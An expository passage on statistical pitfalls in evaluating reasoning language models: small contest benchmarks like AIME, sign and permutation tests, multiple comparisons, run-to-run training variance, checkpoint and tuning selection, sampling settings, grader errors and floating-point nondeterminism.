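A paper can call a difference significant after testing only whether it would persist on the same thirty problems. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) reports statistically significant gains on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 for every model tested, citing means and standard deviations. On AIME 2025, its 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 67.1 ± 3.7% to 70.4 ± 3.8%. If those are standard deviations between runs, ten runs of each version would be just enough to show that the second does better on these thirty problems. But the gain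 of 3.3 points amounts to one problem, and with the problem-selection error of 2.7 points from the worked example, it would be only 1.2 standard errors even with unlimited answers to each problem. The paper's 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 26.9% to 39.0%, which is much harder to attribute to noise.

Averaging many answers can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one has a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other has a 61% chance. With enough samples, the second model tests as significantly better, yet both would get every question right by majority vote. Researchers have to decide separately whether a difference is large enough to matter.

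### Tests for a handful of disagreements

The calculations above rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when two models differ on only a few problems. Exact tests don't need this approximation. The simplest, the sign test, ignores every problem on which the models tie. It then calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each remaining problem were equally likely to favour either model. For right-or-wrong results with one answer per problem, this is the same as the exact form of McNemar's test.

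*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares a new method with an old one on 20 tasks. The new method succeeds on eight tasks where the old one fails, and fails on one where the old one succeeds. The other eleven tasks don't affect the test because both methods have the same outcome on them. The probability that nine fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, so the p-value is 0.039.

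On a 30-problem contest, the test requires the following results for significance at the 5% level:

| Problems lost | Problems that must be won | Lead in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20.0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 23.3 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 26.7 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 30.0 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 30.0 | 0.049 |

If one model wins five problems and loses none, the p-value is 0.0625, so a lead of fewer than six problems can't be significant at the 0.05 level. In the worked example, two equally good models answering once each would disagree on about six of the thirty problems, and one model would have to win all six for the difference to be significant.

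The usual chi-squared approximation to McNemar's test gives p-values that are too small when two models disagree on only a few problems. For six wins and no losses, it gives 0.014, while the exact test gives 0.031. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluations, switches to the exact test when the models disagree on fewer than ten problems.

With several answers per problem, a sign test wastes information, since it counts a lead of 16 correct answers to 15 on one problem the same as a lead of 16 to 0. A permutation test uses the sizes of the differences as well:

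1. For each problem, subtract one model's average from the other's.
2. Reverse the signs of some of these differences at random, as if the two models' labels had been swapped on those problems, and recalculate the overall difference.
3. Repeat this many times, or go through every possible combination of signs.
4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose overall difference, in either direction, is at least as large as the real one.

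If the two models differ on only m problems, there are 2^m combinations, so the p-value can't be smaller than 2/2^m. If they differ on six problems and all six favour the same model, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, however large the differences are.

### Six wins and no losses

This exact result appears in *KACE* (Parashar and Bhandarkar, 2026), which proposes improving a model without training it, by adding short notes distilled from earlier failures to its prompt. Parashar and Bhandarkar ran their method and five alternatives three times each on AIME 2025 and compared them problem by problem with a permutation test.

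| KACE compared with | Lead in points | Problems better / worse / tied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over five answers | 7.8 | 7 / 2 / 21 | 0.121 |
| The same vote with notes from ACE, a rival method | 6.7 | 6 / 0 / 24 | 0.031 |
| KACE's sampling schedule with a prompt from GEPA, another rival | 3.3 | 5 / 3 / 22 | 0.563 |
| KACE without separate notes for medium and hard problems | 3.3 | 4 / 4 / 22 | 0.672 |
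| KACE's sampling schedule without notes | 1.1 | 4 / 3 / 23 | 1.000 |

Only the 6.7-point lead in the table has a p-value below 0.05. The largest lead, 7.8 points, is weaker evidence because it includes two losses, while the 6.7-point lead includes none.

Running five tests also makes a false positive more likely. If all five null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which turns 0.031 into 0.16. After this correction, a method with no losses would need eight wins to reach significance.

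Parashar and Bhandarkar rightly claim only that KACE scored above the alternatives, not that any difference is significant. They note that the smallest p-value comes from one of five uncorrected comparisons and "do not read it as establishing an effect". They also say that all their AIME margins are below the minimum detectable effect. The interval for the 7.8-point lead supports this, since it implies a minimum detectable effect of about 11 points. However, this discussion is in an appendix, and the abstract gives the AIME scores without this warning.

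The same comparison shows the bootstrap's weakness on small tests. The 95% bootstrap interval for KACE's 6.7-point lead runs from 2.2 to 11.1 points, which excludes zero. But none of the thirty problems favoured the rival method, so no resampled set of them could put KACE behind. A McNemar test on the individual runs gave a p-value of 0.070, but the paper treats this test as secondary because it counts three runs on the same problem as independent and pairs runs arbitrarily.

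### Many methods and many benchmarks

Five comparisons are few for this field. Lin and colleagues compared their method with five established algorithms on six benchmarks, making thirty comparisons for each model size. If the methods were equally good, thirty tests at the 5% level would yield 1.5 false positives on average. A Bonferroni correction for thirty tests raises the minimum detectable effect on AIME in the worked example from 8.6 to 12.2 points.

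Comparing every method with every other requires an even larger difference. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, ranked 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 observations, correcting for all 666 comparisons raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

Picking the highest score in a table has a similar effect to running many tests, even if nobody calculates a p-value. With 32 answers per problem and the noise of the worked example, the best and worst of five equally good methods would typically be about 5 points apart on one AIME exam, and the best and worst of nine about 6.4 points apart. The best and worst of the nine RLVR methods that Mao and colleagues compared on AIME 2025 were 4.3 points apart. Their experiment may well have had less noise than the worked example, but a gap of that size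 is not by itself a reason to think that any of the nine is better than the others.

Papers often compare models by their average score over all benchmarks. This helps because it replaces six comparisons with one, but the average is usually unweighted, so the noisiest benchmarks dominate it. Wang warns that averaging a benchmark of about 10,000 questions with one of about 100 is likely to be worse than using the large one alone.

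Wang suggests dividing the difference on each benchmark by its standard error to get a z-score, then combining the z-scores. With equal weights, the combined score is their sum divided by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Suppose a new method gains 5.0 points on AIME with a standard error of 3.0, and loses 1.2 points on MATH-500 with a standard error of 0.6. The plain average is a gain of 1.9 points. But the z-scores are +1.7 and −2.0, which combine to −0.2, so there is no evidence of an improvement. The result on MATH-500, the more precise test, suggests a small loss.

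Leading on all six benchmarks adds less to the evidence from a method's average than it may seem to, because the same two trained models produced every score, and a lucky training run can raise all of a model's scores together. The sign test's p-value, again 0.031, assumes that the six benchmarks are independent tests.

### Why weak tests overstate the effects they find

An underpowered test misses most real effects and exaggerates the ones it finds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains that the exaggeration occurs because unusually large estimates are the most likely to reach significance in such a test.

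Suppose a new training method is truly 2 points better, and researchers test it on thirty AIME problems with 32 answers each. In the worked example, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so an observed difference must reach 6.0 points to be significant. Only about one experiment in ten will find a difference that large. These significant differences will be at least three times the true difference in size, averaging 7.4 points, and about 4% of them will make the better method look worse.

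A reader who sees only the successful experiments will therefore conclude that the method gains about seven points. Better statistics within each paper can't correct this, because every published p-value may already be accurate. The same bias affects papers that skip significance tests, because researchers are less likely to write up a new method that scored below the baseline.

Jarmak describes a case from testing coding agents. One configuration led the baseline by 0.054 on five tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three new runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and both scored 0.800 every time on that task. The original gap came from one unusually low baseline score.

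The problem is older than reasoning models. Jarmak cites a 2020 power analysis by Card and colleagues, who found that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, were too small to establish the improvements researchers reported on them.

Jarmak also warns against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference. A lucky result then appears to come from a powerful test and an unlucky one from a weak test, so the calculation adds almost no information beyond the p-value. Researchers have to choose the difference they want to detect in advance. When a test with a minimum detectable effect of 8.6 points finds no significant difference, it hasn't shown that the two methods are equally good.

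### When thirty problems are enough

Small contests can still separate models that differ a lot. In MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues compared each pair of models with a permutation test and used the results to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number it significantly beats.

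On AIME 2025 alone, the published ranges imply that the test separated roughly four-fifths of the 1,275 pairs among 51 models. Scores ran from 3.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 95.0% for GPT-5, so two models picked at random usually differ by far more than the minimum detectable effect. Balunovic and colleagues also report that rankings on AIME, HMMT and a third contest, CMIMC, correlate above 0.8, and conclude that results on a single contest are generally robust.

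A high correlation across a 90-point range of scores supports broad rankings, but it is weak evidence about how models two points apart compare. Rankings near the top of the table are much less certain. GPT-5 could rank anywhere from first to ninth on AIME, and GPT OSS 120B, which scored 90.0%, anywhere from first to eighteenth. Averaging over four contests with 130 problems narrowed GPT-5's range to between first and fourth. Papers on new training methods nearly always compare models whose scores are as close as those at the top.

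Even these ranges are probably too narrow. MathArena's permutation test swaps individual answers between models instead of swapping all four answers to a problem together, so it treats the 120 answers as independent. GPT-5 got 114 of its 120 answers right and came out significantly better than models with 107. That seven-answer lead could come from two problems that one model always solved and the other almost never did. By a sign test, winning two problems and tying on the other 28 is far from significant. The procedure also doesn't correct for the fifty comparisons behind each model's range.

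The intervals for accuracy have the same flaw. Balunovic and colleagues use p(1 − p)/N for the variance, where p is the score and N is the total number of answers. For the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which scored 55.0%, this gives an interval of ±8.9 points.

Microsoft's runs of that model on the same exam provide a check on this figure. The errors derived from them earlier were 5.8 points from answer sampling and 7.0 from problem selection. With four answers per problem, the 95% interval should therefore be about ±15 points for performance on comparable problems and about ±6 for performance on these thirty alone. The published interval is too narrow for comparable problems and too wide for these thirty.

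## Differences between training runs and the choice of checkpoint

The tests described so far can show that one trained model is better than another. Papers on training methods make the broader claim that one recipe tends to produce better models than another. With one trained model per recipe, the sample size for each recipe is one. If GRPO happened to have a bad run, the other recipe will look better no matter how many problems the two models attempt.

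Runs of the same recipe start from the same base model, but the random seed affects the order of the training problems and the answers the model samples at each step. Suppose one run happens to find a correct answer to a hard problem early on, and the model then uses the same approach on later problems. In another run, all eight sampled answers to that problem are wrong, so the model learns nothing from it. After a few hundred updates, the two models may have learned to solve different problems.

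### Adding training runs to the formula

If researchers train a method R times and give each resulting model N problems with k answers each, the error of the method's average score becomes:

(standard error)² = shared run variance / R + problem-specific run variance / (R × N) + problem-selection variance / N + answer-sampling variance / (R × N × k)

The shared run variance measures how much training runs differ in general ability, which affects their scores on every problem. The problem-specific run variance measures how much they differ in which problems they happen to have learned. A longer test averages out these problem-specific differences, because each run happens to do better on some problems and worse on others. Sampling more answers per problem reduces neither variance, and only more training runs reduce the shared variance.

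Suppose the part of run-to-run variation that is shared across problems has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each of two methods gets one training run. The difference between their scores has a standard error of at least 2.1 points, even with unlimited problems and answers, so the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points. Comparing the models problem by problem doesn't reduce this error, because the random variation in one run is generally independent of that in the other.

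### Two precedents

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that someone using a significance test would have concluded the groups came from different algorithms.

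Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets about two hours of play per game. Published comparisons typically used ten runs or fewer. Agarwal and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and showed that the usual number of runs left so much uncertainty that many published rankings were unreliable. They also found that unusual evaluation procedures could explain most of the gains reported for two of the methods.

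### What repeated runs show in 2026

Several recent RLVR papers have repeated at least some of their training runs. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) proposed GenAC, which trains a second language model to judge, by reasoning in words, how likely a partial solution is to succeed. They trained two baselines, GRPO and VC-PPO, three times each on Qwen3-8B-Base. VC-PPO is a version of PPO that trains its value-predicting network in advance.

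The three GRPO runs scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME 2024, and the single RLOO run scored 24.8%. The paper's main table uses the first GRPO run, so GRPO appears to beat RLOO by 1.7 points. With either of the other two runs, GRPO would have scored below RLOO.

Answer sampling alone could explain the spread in these three scores. Their standard deviation is 1.2 points, and the sampling error in the earlier worked example was about 1.3 points with 16 answers per problem. *DyJR* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement of differences in training because it uses 256 answers per AIME problem, which reduces the sampling error to about 0.3 points. Its three GRPO runs had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on AIME 2025, nearly all of which must come from training.

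Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) provide the third set of measurements in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*. In their method, GRAFT, two different models train side by side, and each learns from the other's answers to some of the problems it got wrong on every attempt. They ran GRPO and GRAFT three times each for every pair of models.

| Method and model | Source | Deviation on AIME 2025 | Deviation on the average of all benchmarks |
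|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | Shan and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| VC-PPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | Shan and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | *DyJR* | 1.8 | not reported |
| DyJR, Qwen3-4B-Base | *DyJR* | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Ex-GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | *DyJR* | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Jang and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, SmolLM3-3B-Base | Jang and colleagues | 2.0 | 1.5 |

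In most of these experiments, the average over five or six benchmarks deviates by less than half a point between training runs, which supports papers that base their claims on that average. DyJR averages 34.1% over three runs, 1.5 points above Ex-GRPO, the strongest baseline, which also reuses old answers. The standard error of that difference is about 0.2 points, so the lead is very unlikely to come from lucky training runs. On AIME 2025 alone, DyJR leads the nearest baseline with repeated runs by 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.0.

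The average is stable when the benchmarks' ups and downs cancel. If DyJR's six benchmarks varied independently between runs, their average would have a deviation of about 0.6 points. The observed deviation is even lower, at 0.3, so there is no sign that some runs were better on everything. For SmolLM3, independent variation would have given the five-benchmark average a deviation of about 0.9 points, but the observed figure is 1.5. Its scores varied by 2.8 points even on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. Some runs were apparently better across most of the tests, and longer tests can't average out such differences between runs.

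All these standard deviations are very uncertain. With three runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.4 points is compatible with a true one anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. Small standard deviations across several experiments are more convincing than a small one in a single experiment.

The GRAFT paper also shows how a ± figure can mislead. In its main table, GRPO on SmolLM3 averages 32.6 ± 0.5, where the 0.5 comes from testing one checkpoint five times. An appendix gives 32.2 ± 1.5 for three separate training runs, so a reader who took 0.5 as the method's uncertainty would underestimate it by a factor of three. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by contrast, the deviation between training runs (0.2) was no larger than the deviation between tests (0.3).

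Repeating the runs also made most of GRAFT's gains a little smaller. The main table shows six gains over GRPO, which average 2.1 points and reach at most 4.5. Over three runs, the average gain is 1.9 points and the largest is 4.0. These figures include the first run, so the gain in the two new runs alone averages about 1.7 points. All six gains stayed positive. The smallest, 0.9 points on SmolLM3 with a different partner, is only about one standard error, but the method passes this check well overall.

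GenAC's result is less certain because Shan and colleagues trained it only once. It scored 51.9% on the six-benchmark average, and the main table compares it with the weakest of the three VC-PPO runs, at 50.4%. Against the mean of those runs, its lead shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1 points. If GenAC varies between runs as much as the baselines do, the p-value is about 0.09 for that lead and about 0.015 for its 1.9-point lead over GRPO's mean. Shan and colleagues write that GenAC is "clearly distinguished from both", which is reasonable for GRPO but too strong for VC-PPO.

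### A small p-value for two models can be weak evidence for a recipe

In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) proposed Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to correct solutions whose kind is rare among the sampled answers. They tested it on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, sampling 256 answers per problem. The Cue-GRPO model solved 29 problems more often than the GRPO model did, 15 less often, and 46 equally often. An exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

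That test compares two trained models. Cao and colleagues then trained models with both methods on two more seeds and compared them by the area under the pass@k curve, which summarises pass@k for every k up to 256. The gains for the three seeds were 1.9, 2.9 and 0.6 points. GRPO alone ranged from 37.6 to 39.9, a wider spread than the average gain of 1.8. Even with the runs matched by seed, the p-value for the average gain is about 0.11. The main table reports the seed with the largest gain. This was probably luck, because that seed is the default for the whole study, but the table still overstates the method's usual gain.

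A larger experiment shows the same issue more starkly. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made 58 GRPO runs to test a way of choosing training problems. They selected the 10% of problems in a collection that least activated 46 attention heads (network components) that matter for reasoning, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B five times on this selection and five times on random selections.

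Training on the chosen problems led to an average score of 85.8% on GSM8K, compared with 83.8% for random ones. A McNemar test on individual GSM8K problems gives a p-value of 0.0003. But the five runs on the chosen problems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the 2.0-point gain is less than two standard errors. GSM8K's 1,319 test problems are plenty for distinguishing two models, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only five training runs.

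Chen and colleagues base their main comparison on runs, because a selection rule is useful only if its advantage "reproduces across training runs". Averaged over the three benchmarks where the method helped, the gain was positive for all five seeds. A two-sided sign test on five positive results out of five gives a p-value of 0.0625, and choosing those three benchmarks after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. The result is promising, but much less conclusive than the p-value of 0.0003 suggests.

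Their data also show that large tests don't guarantee stable results. Runs on the chosen problems had a deviation of 3.9 points on MATH-500, compared with 2.0 on AIME 2024. On MATH-500 the models always took the most probable next token, so answer sampling can't explain the difference. Runs on random selections varied by only 1.3 points on MATH-500, even though each used a different set of problems. Training-run noise can evidently depend on the recipe, so a deviation measured for the baseline may not apply to the new method.

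### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of training runs per method follows from the same reasoning as the minimum detectable effect:

n = 2 × (z_a + z_b)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, d is the gain the researchers want to detect, and z_a and z_b are again 1.96 and 0.84. The factor of 2 is there because both methods' results vary between runs. If their standard deviations differ, the sum of the two variances replaces 2s².

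A standard deviation of 5 points is realistic if each trained model is tested on AIME only once, since answer sampling alone can produce that much variation. Detecting a 5-point gain then requires 2 × 7.85 × 25 / 25 = 15.7, or 16 runs per method. Detecting a 2-point gain requires 99 runs per method.

| Deviation between runs, s | Example | Runs to detect 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
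| 5.0 | AIME with one answer per problem | 16 | 99 | 393 |
| 1.8 | GRPO on AIME 2025 in *DyJR* | 3 | 13 | 51 |
| 1.5 | GRPO on SmolLM3, average of five benchmarks | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.4 | GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, average of six benchmarks | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of s, so reducing the noise saves much training. Sampling 256 answers per problem instead of one takes little compute compared with training, and it could reduce the runs needed for a 2-point comparison on AIME from 99 per method to 13. With a six-benchmark average as stable as the one in the last row, three runs could be enough to detect a one-point gain.

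The smallest entries are too low because the formula assumes that s is known. A single run gives no information about s, and two or three give a poor estimate. In practice three runs per method is about the minimum even when the noise is small. The formula also leaves out the problem-selection error, which more runs can't reduce.

Researchers usually do a single run to save compute, but the compute needed per run varies widely. Each run in *DyJR* took about 640 GPU-hours, so 13 runs of each of two methods would take nearly 17,000. A GRPO run on SmolLM3 took Jang and colleagues about 17 GPU-hours, on newer chips. Thirteen such runs would take less than half the GPU-hours of one DyJR run.

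### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

A training run produces many checkpoints, and researchers have to choose which one to report. If they test all of them on the benchmark and report the best score, that score will usually overstate the checkpoint's accuracy, because picking the highest score favors checkpoints that got lucky on the test.

If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The average excess is 0.85 standard errors for three checkpoints and about 2.1 for 34. On AIME with 16 answers per problem, the standard error from answer sampling is about 1.3 points, so picking the best of ten checkpoints adds about 2 points to the reported score.

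Real checkpoints differ in quality, so the one with the best score may really be better. Their errors are also correlated, because all checkpoints from a run are tested on the same problems and neighbouring ones are similar models. Only the errors they don't share can inflate the best score, so error from the choice of problems adds little to the inflation. The 1.54 figure is a guide to the size of the effect when performance has levelled off late in training.

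Papers commonly report the score of the best checkpoint. *Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposed MMPO, which gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. It tested models on five benchmarks every 20 training steps and reported the best average. One pass through the 7,500 training problems takes about 470 steps, enough for 23 checkpoints. MMPO's average was 0.8 points above GRPO's on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points above it on a 4-billion-parameter model. The results table gives one score per method and doesn't show how much scores varied between runs.

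Choosing every method's checkpoint in the same way makes the comparison fairer, because all the scores are inflated, but the inflation cancels only if the methods' scores fluctuate equally from checkpoint to checkpoint. Suppose two methods' scores fluctuate around the same steady level, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. The best of ten checkpoints will be about 1.5 points too high for the first method and 3.1 for the second, so the less stable method appears 1.5 points better. Gains over the base model are also inflated, since the base model has only one checkpoint.

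Jang and colleagues tested a checkpoint from every fifth training step on the five benchmarks they report, about 34 per run, and used the same rule to choose the best one for each method. They describe this as common practice and cite earlier papers that do it. They then tested the chosen checkpoint five more times instead of simply reporting its best score. Retesting removes the luck in answer sampling, but removing the advantage of choosing a checkpoint that happens to suit these particular problems would require testing on new ones.

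In *DyJR*, always reporting the final checkpoint would have given the same table for the main comparison. The researchers had no separate validation problems and checked the test benchmarks every 80 steps, but the last checkpoint, at step 240, had the best average for every method and run. The paper still lists the procedure as a limitation, since nobody could have known in advance that the last checkpoint would be best.

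### Unequal tuning

Choosing a method's settings by test score has the same effect as choosing a checkpoint that way, and researchers tend to spend more time on the settings of their own method. Suppose ten settings of a new method are all equal to the baseline, and final scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researchers train each setting once and keep the best, the new method will appear, on average, about 1.5 points better than a baseline trained once. Training the baseline three times and keeping its best score would reduce this false lead to about 0.7 points.

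MMPO has a setting, T, that controls how strongly it favours hard problems. Zhang and colleagues compared several values of T on the benchmarks they report, using the larger of their two models (4 billion parameters), and chose the best one, T = 4. They also chose the main setting of one baseline, pass@k training, because it did better than the alternatives they tried, but for another baseline, DMPO, they kept the configuration its developers recommend. MMPO's 2.1-point lead over DMPO on the larger model may therefore be partly due to tuning. Tuning could also explain why MMPO led GRPO by 2.6 points on the larger model but only 0.8 on the smaller one, for which the paper shows no comparison of T values. A real difference between the two models could explain this equally well.

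To correct this bias, researchers have to train the winning configuration again. Retesting the same model isn't enough, because a lucky training run produces a model that really is better on the test. Retraining eliminated a one-point lead in GRAFT, a method that ignores a partner's answer if the receiving model assigns it too low a probability. Jang and colleagues set the probability threshold using their first pair of models. With one training run each, SmolLM3 scored 37.1% at a threshold of 0.8 and 36.1% at 0.9. When they trained the model twice more at 0.8, its three-run average was also 36.1%.

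## Sampling settings, prompts, graders and hardware

The same checkpoint can score differently depending on how randomly its words are sampled, how long its answers may be, how the prompt presents the problem, which program grades the answers and which machines run the model. Some of these choices can change an AIME score by more than a new training method usually improves it, but for others, much of the reported effect is noise.

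### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, z. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature, T:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ / T))

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always takes the most likely token. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales again.

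Suppose a solution has reached the words "We can now", and the model has four possible next words:

| Setting | factor | square | substitute | guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 63.2% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 70.1% | 29.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

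Temperature affects which words top-p keeps. At temperature 0.6, the two most likely words have a combined probability just over 90%, so top-p also drops "substitute", which it keeps at temperature 1.

A solution can be thousands of tokens long, so small changes in the risk of error at each step add up. If 100 steps each carry a 1% risk of a token that ruins the solution, the model has a 37% chance of avoiding all such errors. Halving the risk at each step raises that chance to 61%. A low temperature can reduce this risk, but it also makes a model repeat the same mistake across answers, and greedy decoding can leave it repeating text in a loop.

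Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 with top-p fixed at 0.9, then at eleven top-p values with temperature fixed at 0.8. Changing the temperature shifted a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p shifted it by up to 8. Higher temperatures generally gave better scores that varied more between runs, while higher top-p values improved scores without making them less stable.

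Some of this variation is answer-sampling noise. Single AIME runs of these models have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so the sweeps' ten-run averages have a standard error of 1.8. If top-p had no effect, the best and worst of a model's eleven averages would typically differ by nearly 6 points, and the largest such difference among nine models would be about 8. The 8-point difference is therefore not evidence that top-p matters, although the general upward trend suggests a small effect. The 15-point difference for temperature is far too large to be noise.

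### The settings in published papers

Hochlehnert and colleagues also collected the AIME 2024 settings for 21 published models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, with one model's unstated, and token limits from 3,000 to 32,768. The number of answers per problem ranged from 1 to 64. A selection shows the spread:

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Token limit | Answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
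| R1-Distill, all sizes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1-7B | 0 | not stated | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

Comparisons within one family are safer than this spread suggests. The seven models in the full table that were trained with reinforcement learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model all used its temperature, top-p and token limit, though the number of answers ranged from 5 to 64. Comparisons are riskier between families, or when a paper copies a baseline's score from another paper without checking the settings.

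### Answers cut off by the token limit

A response that reaches the token limit before giving a final answer scores zero, even if its reasoning so far is correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit reduced scores on AIME, AMC and MATH-500. The score usually drops by less than the share of responses cut off, because long responses are less likely to be correct even without a cutoff. The study found that longer responses were less accurate even among those that finished well before the limit.

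Token limits can favour a training method that merely shortens responses. Suppose two models would each get half their answers right without a token limit. Under a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30% of the first model's responses are too long, and a third of those would have been right, so it scores 40%. The second model always finishes within the limit and scores 50%. Shorter responses are useful because they take less compute, but the 10-point lead isn't evidence of better mathematical reasoning and would disappear under a generous limit.

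Researchers don't always control the limit on response length. When Balunovic and colleagues test commercial models for MathArena, they flag suspiciously short outputs, because the company hosting a model may cap its responses. If they find many short outputs, they may run the model again through another provider.

### Chat templates and problem texts

Instruction-tuned models are given extra training to follow requests, using conversations in which special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. A chat template puts these markers around a problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three formats: a math prompt inside the template, the template alone, and the bare problem. Models did best with the math prompt and template together, and instruction-tuned models lost accuracy without a template. Some base models do better on bare problems, so using a template can also make a baseline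 look too weak.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied less obvious evaluation choices in *Evaluation is All You Need*, mainly on four R1-Distill models with 64 answers per problem. Scores differed by up to 3.9 points between copies of the same AIME exam. Some copies omit the code that describes the figures, and models usually did better when it was included. The difference between two averages of 64 runs has a standard error of about 1 point, so noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.9.

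Moving the instruction "Let's think step by step" from after the problem to before it changed scores by less than 2 points, which could easily be noise. Two estimates of the smallest model's score on AIME 2024 were 31.2% from 64 runs and 29.1% from about 93 runs.

### Correct answers marked wrong

A grading program has to find the final answer in a response, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the answer key. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples of correct answers that a rule-based grader can reject. In one, the key has "f(x) = 2 x" and the model wrote "f(x)=2x", so only the spaces differ. In another, the model wrote ∞ where the key has +∞.

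Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that rule-based graders mostly make errors of this kind. In one audit they describe, four configurations of widely used graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. They also cite a finding that how the answer is extracted can change scores on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, by up to 10 points.

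Graders' error rates also depend on the problems. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the Qwen-Math grader accepted almost no wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct ones on MATH but 14% on Skywork-OR1, a set of training problems. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), from the makers of that set, compared five graders and found that two of them were more likely both to accept wrong answers and to reject correct ones.

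AIME avoids most of these problems because its answers are whole numbers. But a grader can fail to find the answer in a model's response, and one that compares text exactly would reject 33 if the answer key has 033. Grading errors distort a comparison when they affect one model more than the other. RLVR rewards whatever format the training grader accepts, so a trained model may have fewer correct answers rejected for their formatting than its base model.

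Even a few grading errors matter on a 30-problem contest, so Balunovic and colleagues check their parser against a language model that judges whether each answer matches the key. They inspect disagreements by hand, along with cases where the correct answer appears in the reasoning but the parser doesn't extract it.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

Greedy decoding often gives different answers when it is run again on the same prompt, even though it involves no random choices. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of additions.

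Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The smallest number above 1 that it can store is about 1.0078. Rounding can therefore make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) illustrates this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

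A graphics processor (GPU) handles several prompts together in a batch. The batch size affects how the GPU splits up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The number of GPUs sharing the model has a similar effect. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who argue that changing server load is the main reason online models give varying outputs. A busier server runs larger batches, so other people's requests can change the answer to the same prompt.

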